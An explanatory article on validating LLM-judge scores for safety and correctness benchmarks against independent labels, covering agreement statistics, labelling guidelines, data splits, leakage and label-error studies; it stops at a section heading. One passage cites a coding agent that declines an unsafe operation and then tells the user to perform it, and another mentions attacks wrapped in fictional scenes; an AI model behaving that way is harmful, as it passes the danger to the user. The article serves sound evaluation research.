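# Ground-truth validation of safety and correctness metrics for large language models

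## What ties a score to a ground truth

Ground-truth validation means checking an evaluation score against verdicts that someone reached without using the system that produced the score. The need for it has grown with large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in response to a prompt. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how often a model's answers are correct and how often they are harmful, which means grading thousands of free-text responses. Most teams don't have time to read them all, so evaluators commonly use a second language model as the grader. That model also makes errors, and its scores alone don't show which grades are wrong.

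### The parts of an evaluation

The model under test receives a prompt and writes a response. The judge, an LLM prompted or trained to grade, receives that response with instructions and returns a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to grade, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template with the criteria), ⊕ joins the two, and P is the judge, which generates the evaluation E piece by piece, like any other text. E may be a yes or no, a choice between two responses, or a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Gu and colleagues note that nothing in this basic definition guarantees a reliable evaluation.

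The instructions often contain a rubric, a list of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. They may also contain a reference answer, which the judge is given as the correct or expected response. A reference answer is an input to the grading and does not by itself establish whether a given response is right. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) used LLM judges to rate replies from nine models and one human across 1,000 conversations. It treated the human replies as a baseline for comparison, explicitly not as absolute ground truth.

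A label is a verdict on one response (harmful or not, correct or not) that people or a program reached without using the judge under test. The aggregate score is the number the evaluators publish, which may be a mean, a percentage correct, or an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests where they count the attack as having produced a harmful response).

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), the international standard for such terms, defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and notes that this value need not correspond to the real world. Whoever recorded it may have been wrong. For validation, it matters that the verdicts come from a source independent of the judge, so that they can contradict the score. Such a source is called a ground-truth anchor.

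### What each kind of anchor can settle

A program can label outcomes that leave a trace code can inspect. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a safety benchmark for LLM agents (models that act through software tools), uses deterministic code instead of a judge to check permissions, tool receipts and the final state of the system. The developers had a separately written evaluator recompute 1,200 reference cases and found no mismatch, and the checks caught all 2,000 records that the developers had deliberately altered. They acknowledge that these tests show only consistency with specifications they wrote themselves, since no human annotators had confirmed the policy's meaning or the labels. People therefore still have to decide whether what the program records counts as a violation.

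Code checks cannot settle cases where the harm lies in the wording. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, relies primarily on deterministic checks of the workspace and uses a judge for what rules cannot decide, such as an agent that declines to perform an unsafe operation and then tells the user to perform it. A run counts as a violation if either the rules or the judge find one, so the judge can add violations to the total but not remove any, and only those found by the rules are grounded in code. Many benchmarks have no such checks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes LLM judges as the dominant scoring method because rule checks, though reliable, are hard to extend to new categories of risk.

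A verified answer ties a score to a ground truth when a question has only one correct answer, such as a sum or a date. Someone establishes the answer once, and each response is then right or wrong by comparison. This seldom helps with safety, where good responses can take many forms.

For those cases, evaluators use adjudicated expert labels, which several specialists produce by rating each response separately and then settling their differences. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a similar process for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The researchers checked that licensed clinicians rated consistently with one another, took the clinicians' consensus as the reference standard, and compared an LLM judge with it under the same rubric. The judge mostly agreed with the clinicians, and when it didn't, it was usually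 stricter. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) follows much the same procedure for users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the paper lists expert raters among future improvements, so its consensus labels carry less authority than "clinically validated" might suggest. Even the best expert labels can't establish how a response would have affected a patient, because they record only what competent people conclude about it.

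The last kind of anchor is a written policy that trained raters apply. Raters need a policy because whether a text is harmful depends on how "harmful" is defined. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. A prompt has a representation z, consisting of a safety category and a severity level, and a policy s maps z to a label, y = μ_s(z). Under the paper's own policy, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" is labeled "safe" because it touches the category of violence and hate at low severity. The same request about alcohol could be acceptable under one country's policy and unsafe under another's.

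The ground truth for "harmful" therefore depends on an agreed operational definition. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied its policy to several existing benchmarks and flipped some of the original labels, but stressed that a flip did not make the original wrong, since each dataset has its own definition of harm. Raters who apply a policy can settle whether a response breaks it, but not whether the policy is a good one. They also disagree because of slips, ambiguous wording or differences in values, as *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) illustrates.

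Labels called "ground truth" are not always independent of the judge they are used to test. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, takes its "ground truth" from the majority vote of five LLMs that applied written rules. These models can make the same errors as the judge. The project's independent evidence is a human check of 80 sampled items per language, which agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time on average.

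### A mean of 4.2

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 risky prompts, and its authors have written an "expected behaviour" for each in free text. In one prompt, a user asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, and the expected behaviour is "decline to answer". A judge rates how well each response matches the expected behaviour from 1 to 5, and the evaluators report a mean of 4.2.

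This is close to real practice. In *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for agents that plan physical actions, the gold standard is a natural-language "expected action" field with constraints such as "action A must precede action B", and a judge based on GPT-4 compares the agent's plan with it. (The headline figure there is the share of cases without a violation, not a mean rating.)

A mean rating can hide complete failures even if every rating is right. Eighty 5s and twenty 1s average 4.2, as do twenty 5s and eighty 4s, but a fifth of the responses fail completely in the first set and none do in the second. The larger problem is that inferring "this model is fairly safe" from a 4.2 depends on three links that nobody has tested.

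1. The reference has to be right. Telling people which cleaners they must never mix is ordinary safety advice, so "decline to answer" may be the wrong expectation for that prompt.
2. Matching the reference has to mean being safe or correct. A response can decline and then name a website with a recipe. It matches the expected refusal and is still harmful.
3. The judge has to measure the match. It may give a 5 to a long, courteous response that did something else entirely.

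The second link has failed in practice. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines an experiment with several cooperating LLMs. The experiment was meant to measure false assertions, but its scoring counted any statement judged incompatible with the truth, including accurate reports that a teammate had made a mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the failure when the researchers scored their labels in the original way, so a better judge would not have helped. The extra counts were also more common under one experimental condition than another, which biased the comparison.

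Without independently labelled responses, the evaluators have no way to show that the 4.2 is wrong. They might run the judge again and get 4.2, or try another judge and get 4.1, but they could get either result whether 95 of the 100 responses are safe or only 60 are. To check the score, trained raters could mark the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's ratings. If they mark 15 of the responses that received a 4 or 5 as unsafe, the evaluators know that the score overstated the model's safety, and they can read those 15 to find out which link failed. Researchers can also test a single link, for instance by deliberately giving the judge a false reference.

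When a question has only one acceptable answer, a verified reference partly ties the score to the ground truth. If the prompt asks for the year of a treaty and somebody has checked the year, the reference is right, and a response is correct if and only if it matches. The third link, the judge's reading of the response, can still fail, for example when a response gives two dates. That error is easy to find because anyone can compare the response with the answer.

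### Counting the judge's errors

Once labels exist, evaluators can sort the responses into a confusion matrix by label and judge verdict. A 1-to-5 rating needs a cut-off first, such as counting everything below 4 as "harmful". Here, "positive" means harmful. In a test of correctness, it would usually mean correct, so "false positive" and "false negative" would describe different errors.

| | Judge returns "harmful" | Judge returns "safe" |
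|---|---|---|
| Label is harmful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Label is safe | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

For example, two judges might label the same 100 responses, 10 of which are harmful. Judge A returns "safe" for any input. Judge B flags 8 of the 10 harmful responses and 9 of the 90 safe ones.

| Measure | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 90% | 89% |
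| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 47% |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0 | 0.53 |

The judge that never detects anything has the higher accuracy, but its sensitivity, the share of truly harmful responses that it flags, is zero. Specificity is the share of safe responses that a judge leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is. If only 1 response in 100 were harmful, Judge B would have a precision of about 7% with the same sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator also needs sensitivity and specificity to correct a judge's total for its errors.

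Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the labels but the proportions of "harmful" and "safe" in each stayed the same. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a negative kappa is worse than chance. For Judge A, p_o is 0.90. The judge returns "safe" 100% of the time and the labels are "safe" 90% of the time, so p_e is 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90, and kappa is 0. Judge B has a p_o of 0.89 and returns "harmful" 17% of the time, so p_e is 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / 0.236, or 0.53.

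The gap between raw agreement and kappa appears in published validations. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge's severity ratings of counselling dialogues with two human annotators' ratings and with the ratings on which both annotators agreed. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, which the paper describes as strong alignment, but kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387, or "fair" on the conventional scale. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of between 64% and 80%.

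In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of 11 LLMs with human annotations on 20 datasets, using kappa to measure agreement where the labels were categories. GPT-4o reached 0.84 on one instruction-following dataset and −0.24 on DICES-990, one of the safety sets. Individual human raters reached only 0.27 against the pooled human verdict on DICES-990, so its labels were a weak standard. The figures are also poor evidence about current judges because the models date from 2024. The variation between tasks is the more durable finding, and it led the researchers to recommend validating a judge against human labels for the particular task.

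### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to turn abstract concepts into numbers, and argues that research on LLM judges has concentrated on reliability. Its framework has four levels. In the 4.2 example, the broad idea of safety is the background concept, a written safety policy would be the systematised concept, the judge with its prompt and references is the measure, and 4.2 is the score. Random error makes the score vary between runs and so affects reliability, while systematic error shifts it in one direction and affects validity. Using more runs and prompts reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

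In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a perfectly reliable but invalid judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They define S as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and R as the probability that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that never changed its verdict would score S = 1 and R = 0. Across seven real judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319. People, not models, decided which edits should change the verdict.

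Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels is not enough to establish validity. Correlation with people is evidence of what they call convergent validity, and it counts only if the human ratings were already valid. Their main example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies gave judges other definitions of fluency, or none, with scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and then reported correlations with the same human ratings. These correlations are hard to interpret because the judges and the annotators may not have rated the same quality.

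Their position paper draws on a selective reading of the literature, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how large it is. Evaluators also still need labels. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends validating judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Even a flawed label can contradict a judge if it comes from an independent source. But the source of the labels matters as much as the judge's rate of agreement with them. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public label sets. Some of a judge's agreement with those labels could come from the same features.

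## How labelled evaluation sets are built and split

Most written advice on building a labelled set for a judge comes from practitioners describing what worked for them, and few controlled experiments support it. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, have written much of this advice. They open their *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025) by warning that it offers "sharp opinions", not universal truths. They mostly have commercial assistants in mind, so developers of safety benchmarks have to adapt some of the steps.

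### Defining the failure and choosing responses

Building a labelled evaluation set starts with describing a failure narrowly enough that a rater can answer yes or no. "Does this response tell the reader how to produce a toxic gas?" is easier to answer consistently than the vaguer "Is this response safe?" To find out which failures matter, Husain and Shankar recommend that a domain expert read at least 100 traces (full records of individual sessions with the system), write free-form notes on whatever went wrong, and group the notes by type of failure. A safety benchmark usually starts from a written policy instead, but reading responses early still shows its developers which parts of the policy come up.

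Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail labels to 1-to-5 ratings because annotators differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 and often choose middle values to avoid a hard decision. Where degree matters, they suggest several yes/no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears. Yan (2025) reports in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* that stakeholders sometimes ask for finer scores so they can move the threshold later, but that none has ever moved it.

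The labelled responses should resemble those the judge will grade. A random sample from one model will consist mostly of easy, safe answers on common topics, so evaluators often stratify: they divide the responses by model, topic and difficulty, then draw some from each combination. Five models, eight topics and two levels of difficulty make 80 combinations, so 200 labels provide only two or three for each. That adds variety but is far too few to estimate how well the judge does on any one combination.

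A labelled set needs subtle failures as well as blatant ones, because any judge looks good when every failure is blatant. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Google guide published on Chrome for Developers, calls for both kinds. Its demonstration app writes company mottos and picks colours, and one subtle failure is a motto that is slightly too formal for a playful brand. If real failures are scarce, Yan generates responses with smaller, weaker models. In his experience, their unintended mistakes look more like failures in real use than the defects a strong model produces on request. These mistakes may still be easier to spot than those of the deployed model.

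### Guidelines and borderline cases

The short grading guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) are an example of rules for borderline cases. Nine models answered the same 400 trivia questions, each of which had a list of accepted answers. Human raters marked a response as correct if it meant the same as one of the accepted answers, and the guidelines included separate rules for cases that this criterion left open.

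| Response, where the accepted answer is "December 20" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "December" | incorrect, because it is underspecified |
| "December 20, in Paris" | correct, unless the extra detail is wrong or conflicts with the rest |
| A sentence of thanks for the question, followed by the right date | correct, because wordiness doesn't count against it |

A rater who couldn't decide, perhaps for lack of knowledge, could mark the response "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" so that the researchers could review it.

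None of these rulings follows from the word "correct". A more lenient grader might accept "December", which would raise the score of any model that tends to answer vaguely. Thakur and colleagues also based the judges' prompts on the human guidelines, which avoids the mismatched definitions that Chehbouni and colleagues found in studies using SummEval.

Guidelines for harm need similar rulings on how to label a response whose dangerous instructions wouldn't work, or one that refuses and then explains the general chemistry. If the guidelines don't cover such cases, each rater will make up their own rule.

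### Criteria drift

People also change their criteria once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, collects the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and selects automatic checks that agree with them. The responses they graded came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was asked to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets.

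Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the responses varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some participants also changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria as they grade. Even participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria revised those criteria later.

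The study is small. Its participants volunteered through a Twitter post and spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, and the paper doesn't report what share of grades would have changed. They also graded by their own preferences, whereas raters who apply a fixed safety policy have less room to drift. But the task was simple and the participants had experience with LLMs, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the drift.

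Each existing label reflects the criteria the rater held at that moment, so early and late labels in the same file may rest on different criteria. Raters who try to stay consistent can also end up applying a rule they no longer believe in. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, only to match earlier grades.

When a rule changes, the team has to update the labels it affects, as *AI Evals*, a longer guide on Husain's site (hamel.dev), also advises. This doesn't always mean relabelling everything. If the new rule is looser, raters only need to recheck the earlier fails, since no pass can become a fail. If it is stricter, or adds another way to fail, they only need to recheck the earlier passes. These labels are much easier to find if each one is stored with the version of the guidelines the rater used.

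The sources disagree about when to write the guidelines. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts define a strict rubric before they label anything. According to hamel.dev, a detailed rubric written too early makes reviewers overlook problems that it doesn't list. Criteria drift supports the second view for exploratory work, but a measurement needs fixed rules. A sensible compromise is to draft the guidelines, grade a pilot batch, revise them, and freeze them before labelling the final test set. The labelling order should also be random. If the oldest labels go into development and the newest into the test, the judge will be tested on a different rule from the one it was tuned to.

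### Two raters, and what to do when they differ

At least two people should label each response, or at least a large shared sample, without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. With only one rater, nobody can tell whether a label reflects a clear case or that rater's personal habits. hamel.dev recommends a single domain expert for most small and medium-sized companies, partly to avoid long arguments. This is reasonable when the product has to meet that expert's taste, but a published claim that a model is safe has to hold for people with no connection to the expert.

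Hiding the judge's verdict keeps the labels independent. This conflicts with a time-saving tip in Chrome for Developers, which has an LLM produce the first labels and rationales for experts to check and correct. Experts reading quickly may accept a plausible verdict that they wouldn't have reached themselves, which brings back the problem with BabelSafe's model-made labels. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, instead want a person to annotate the first 30 traces alone, because an agent's early guesses can bias that person's judgement.

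The next step is to measure agreement before the raters discuss their labels. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure for two raters. Thakur and colleagues used the similar Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled label proportions. They argue that kappa, which uses each rater's own proportions, corrects for some of the difference between the raters that it should measure.

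Three raters graded 1,200 of the trivia answers, and the majority verdict became the label. On average, a rater matched the majority on 98.5% of answers, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. This slightly overstates agreement between raters, because each rater's own vote helps form the majority. If each of the three dissents on about 1.5% of answers, roughly 4.4% of answers lack a unanimous verdict and any two raters agree on about 97%. Agreement is still very high, and the researchers used it to justify having a single rater grade the remaining answers. They had chosen trivia because people agree about it. Raters agree much less about harm, so relying on a single rater is hard to justify for harm labels.

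Practitioners use different conventional thresholds for acceptable agreement. Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts, while Yan counts 0.4 to 0.6 as substantial and anything above 0.7 as excellent. Kappa estimates from small sets are also imprecise. If two raters agree on 34 of 40 responses, with passes and fails evenly balanced, kappa is 0.70, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.92. Chrome for Developers advises teams to revise the rubric and repeat the rating until they reach 0.61. Each repeat needs fresh responses, because people who have just discussed an item will agree about it whether or not the new wording is clearer.

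After measuring agreement, the team adjudicates, or settles the final label for each disputed response. A majority vote is quick if there are three raters, but it doesn't show why they differed. In the slower procedure described on hamel.dev, the raters ask which part of the guidelines caused the disagreement, add a rule or an example that covers it, and relabel the affected items. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

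Some responses remain ambiguous even then. Dropping them makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose 15 of 100 responses are ambiguous, and the judge matches the label on 80 of the 85 clear ones, or 94%. If it matches the expert's ruling on only 8 of the other 15, its agreement over the whole set is 88%. Evaluators can keep the ambiguous responses, mark them, and report agreement both with and without them. A large number of ambiguous responses usually means that the definition of the failure is still too vague.

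### Train, dev and test

Once the labels are final, the team divides the responses into three parts.

- The train set supplies the examples that go into the judge's prompt, or the data for fitting the judge if it is a trained classifier.
- The dev set (short for development) is for revising the judge. The team runs the judge on it, reads the disagreements with the labels, changes the prompt or the underlying model, and tries again.
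- The test set stays out of sight until the changes are finished. The team then runs the judge on it once and reports the result.

The dev score can't serve as the final result, even if no dev response ever appears in the prompt. Every time the team keeps a change because the dev score rose, some information about the dev responses enters the judge. After many rounds, the judge may do well on those responses and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. For example, a developer might see the judge wrongly pass three responses that begin with a disclaimer, and add an instruction to fail any response that does so. The dev score goes up, although the instruction may be wrong for most other responses that begin this way.

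### How many labels are enough

Husain and Shankar now recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, with 10–20% for train, 40–45% for dev and 40–45% for test. The train share is small because a prompt has room for only a few examples, though a trained classifier may need more training examples. An earlier version appears in a set of instructions for coding agents that Husain and Shankar released in March 2026 (*Evals Skills for Coding Agents*). That version, as listed in skills.sh's *validate-evaluator* (2026), uses the same split but only about 100 traces.

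| Source | Labelled responses | Kept for the final test | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | about 100, half of them failures | 40–45% | above 90% on dev for both failures and passes |
| Husain and Shankar, September 2026 | 100–200 per type of failure | 40–45%, if possible with 30–50 passes and 30–50 failures | no fixed figure |
| Yan | over 200, with 50–100 failures | 25% | priority to catching failures, with decent precision |
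| Chrome for Developers, basic judge | 30–50 | a separate 20 | for example, 85% agreement |

The September advice produces too small a test set at 100 labels, the bottom of its range. A 45% share is 45 responses, or about 22 of each class, and reaching 30 passes and 30 failures in the test set takes roughly 135 labels. Yan's recipe can also leave too few failures for testing. If 50 of 200 responses are failures, a quarter held back for testing contains only 12 or 13 of them.

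Size matters because the judge's sensitivity depends only on the harmful responses in the test set, and its specificity only on the safe ones. The Wilson score interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty. If the judge catches a share p of n harmful responses, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table applies this to three judges that each caught 90% of the harmful responses. Its last column gives the probability that a judge with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch at least 90% by luck.

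| Harmful responses caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Chance for a judge whose true sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 21% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | 5% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% | under 0.1% |

The first row is about what a balanced set of 100 labels provides. A judge that misses three in ten harmful responses is still compatible with that result. Some software nevertheless applies a fixed pass mark. Drupal's *Trusting your judges*, documentation for an evaluation tool in the Drupal publishing system, treats a judge as trusted once both rates reach 0.90, and cites Husain and Shankar for the figure. At 20 responses per class, a judge with a true rate of 80% would reach that mark on a given class about one time in five. (Drupal counts a passed response as "positive" and hamel.dev counts an error as "positive", so "true positive rate" means opposite things in the two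 documents.)

The Chrome guidance is less demanding because it aims to get a small team started. Its example set has 10 passes and 20 failures because a judge meant to catch bad output needs more examples of failures. With that mix, a judge can meet the 85% agreement target while rejecting many good responses. If it catches all 20 failures but wrongly rejects 4 of the 10 good responses, it agrees with people on 26 of 30, or 87%. The guide's sequel for expert judges switches to precision and recall (sensitivity) and suggests aiming for 100% recall on toxic mottos, which is hard to confirm with a small test set. Even if a judge catches 20 out of 20, the confidence interval for its recall reaches down to 84%, and toxic mottos are rare enough that a final test of 15 to 20 responses might contain only one or two.

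The final test is also too small to detect much overfitting. Under the Chrome guidance, developers should suspect overfitting if agreement falls sharply on the 20 unseen responses. But agreement on 14 out of 20, or 70%, has an interval of 48% to 85%, so a fall from 85% to 70% could just about be chance. Both guides also recommend bootstrapping, which gives a rough idea of the sampling error by drawing repeated random samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. Bootstrapping can't reveal overfitting if the developers tuned the judge on the same items, and it can't add kinds of failure that those items lack.

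Thirty to fifty labels are useful for finding major faults in a judge and in the guidelines, but they are too few to support a published error rate.

### Leakage and splitting by group

All these intervals assume that the responses are independent of one another and that the test responses are new to the judge. Leakage breaks the second assumption. It occurs when the test set shares something with the train or dev set that the responses the judge grades later won't share.

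The most obvious case is a shared prompt. Thakur and colleagues' trivia set has nine answers to each of 400 questions, or 3,600 in all. Suppose a team tuning a judge on this set split the answers at random and put 45% in the test set. For any test answer, the chance that the other eight answers to its question were all in the test set too would be 0.45⁸, or less than 0.2%. Almost every test answer would therefore have the same question and accepted answers as one the team had already used. A judge that had learned to grade only those questions would appear able to grade trivia in general.

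Models and attacks leak in the same way. If one model opens every refusal with the same phrase, a judge can learn the phrase and do well on that model's test responses even if it is poor at recognising refusals. An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same trick, such as wrapping each harmful request in the same fictional scene. A trained classifier may learn to recognise the scene and then fail on attacks that use a different trick.

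The remedy is to split by group, so that all responses that share a prompt, model or attack family go in the same part. The right grouping depends on how the judge will be used. If it will grade models that don't exist yet, the test set should contain models that appear nowhere in the training or development sets, since a judge can do much worse on new models and attacks than on familiar ones.

Holding out several factors at once leaves much of the data out of both the development and test sets. Ten models and five attack families make 50 combinations. If the test set contains only three unseen models under two unseen families, it has 6 combinations, and development can use the 21 formed by the other seven models and three families. The remaining 23 pair a held-out model or family with one used in development, so they belong in neither set, although the team can report on them separately.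 Grouping also reduces how much information the labels carry. A hundred responses to 20 prompts are less informative than a hundred responses to different prompts, so the standard formula, which assumes independent responses, gives a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Oversampling rare harms

If 1 response in 100 is harmful, raters would have to read about 5,000 random responses to find 50 harmful ones. Evaluators avoid this by oversampling, or deliberately including more harmful responses than occur in practice. Provided that the harmful responses they pick are typical of harmful responses in general, and the safe ones of safe responses, sensitivity and specificity don't change. Precision does, as it did for Judge B when harm became rarer:

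precision = (sensitivity × h) / (sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)),

where h is the share of responses that are harmful. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the two rates that hamel.dev uses as illustrations, precision is 94% on a labelled set that is half harmful and 14% where 1 response in 100 is. Raw agreement and kappa also depend on the mix. Evaluators should therefore calculate precision for the share of harm they expect in use, or measure it on a separate random sample.

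How a team finds extra harmful responses can introduce its own bias. Yan suggests running a reasonably precise judge over unlabelled responses and sending the likely failures to human annotators. This saves a lot of reading, but the annotators never see the harmful responses that the judge misses. If the team then tests the same judge on that set, the judge's sensitivity will look too high. Annotators can detect the problem by also labelling a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. Other ways of finding failures, such as user complaints or a different model, reduce the bias but also miss some failures.

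### How a test set wears out

A test set gives an unbiased result the first time it is used. If that result leads the team to revise the judge and test it again on the same set, the team has started using the test set as a dev set. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a judge on the same 20 harmful responses, and every version has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version would catch 18 or more would be about 90%. With 50 harmful responses, the chance that at least one would catch the same proportion (45 or more) would be about 39%. Versions of the same judge tend to miss the same responses, so the real chances are lower, but choosing the best of ten still overstates its sensitivity.

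When a judge has overfitted, hamel.dev recommends returning to development and then using a new, untouched test set. The old test set can join the development set. Teams that expect several rounds can label a reserve at the start, all under the same guidelines, and use part of it each time. They should also record every run on the test set, including those they don't report. Chrome for Developers advises realigning a judge whenever its underlying model changes or the application changes fundamentally. Each realignment needs another unused test set.

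### The benchmark has its own split

Benchmarks also have dev and test splits, which are easy to confuse with the judge's. A benchmark's split divides the prompts used to score models, so that developers don't tune or train their models on the prompts that produce the final score. The judge's split divides labelled responses, so that evaluators don't tune the judge on the responses used to measure its error rates.

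A benchmark may keep 500 test prompts secret from every model developer and still use a judge that nobody has compared with human labels. Another may validate its judge carefully, but on responses to public prompts that the models have already seen in training, so the judge is accurate and the models' scores are inflated. If ten models answer 500 prompts, there are 5,000 responses to grade. Raters might label 200 of those and divide them into 30 for train, 85 for dev and 85 for test, keeping all the responses to a prompt in the same split. The benchmark's score would still come from all 5,000.

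Sample size also matters for different reasons in the two sets. Yan gives the example of a product that must have a defect rate below 5%. If 3% of 200 outputs are defective, the 95% interval is 3% ± 2.4 points, and its upper end is above the limit. With 400 outputs and the same rate, the interval narrows to ± 1.7 points and the product passes. These intervals account for sampling error but not for wrong verdicts. If a judge with 95% specificity supplied the verdicts, a product with no defects would show a defect rate of about 5%, however many outputs the team graded.

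## Studies of errors and disagreement in the labels

Several research teams have had people re-examine labels that others treated as ground truth. The early work dealt with test sets whose answers were supposed to be clear. Safety data poses a further difficulty, because two careful people can give different verdicts without either being wrong.

### Errors in widely used test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten common datasets (six of images, three of text and one of audio). Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they flagged the items where a classifier's prediction conflicted with the given label. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked only a random sample of the flagged items. A label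 counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

On average, 51% of the flagged labels failed this check. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (users' doodles). For ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled by object, it was about 6%.

These estimates are lower bounds because the crowd workers saw only flagged items. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16% of the labels, so the researchers estimated that the true figure for ImageNet was closer to 20%. That figure overstates the share of wrong labels because it includes photographs that fit both the given label and an alternative. Such photographs made up more than half of the problem cases in the unflagged sample, and only 3.2% of the sample had a clearly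 better label.

The label errors had little effect on the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but correcting them almost reversed the ranking on the mislabelled photographs alone. NASNet, the best model by the original labels, fell to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the labels. The selection method may also have contributed, because a ResNet-50 classifier had flagged these photographs and the corrected labels were the ones it had predicted, which would favour similar models. The researchers also estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%, so a noisier test set could favour the wrong model.

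Language-model benchmarks have similar faults. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. They first checked whether the question and options were clear. They then checked whether exactly one option was right and whether it was the one in the answer key, consulting the original source where they could find it.

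More than 9% of the sampled MMLU questions had an error. The sample took the same number of questions from every subject, so the researchers reweighted it by subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions, many of them easy questions with the wrong answer in the key. In Formal Logic, one answer key listed (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. Annotators' agreement on whether a question had an error varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.64 in Human Sexuality to 1.0 in Formal Logic.

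Removing the faulty Virology questions raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 57% to 93% and moved it from 16th place to first. But only 43 sound questions remained, so it led the models in fifth place, at 91%, by a single question. Faulty questions can't explain the paper's largest drop, GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% in Human Sexuality, because at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty for both scores to describe the same set of answers. A difference in how the two runs were scored is more likely. The MMLU study is therefore good evidence that the answer key distorted absolute scores in some subjects, but weaker evidence about which model was best.

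### Answer keys that experts or programs had checked

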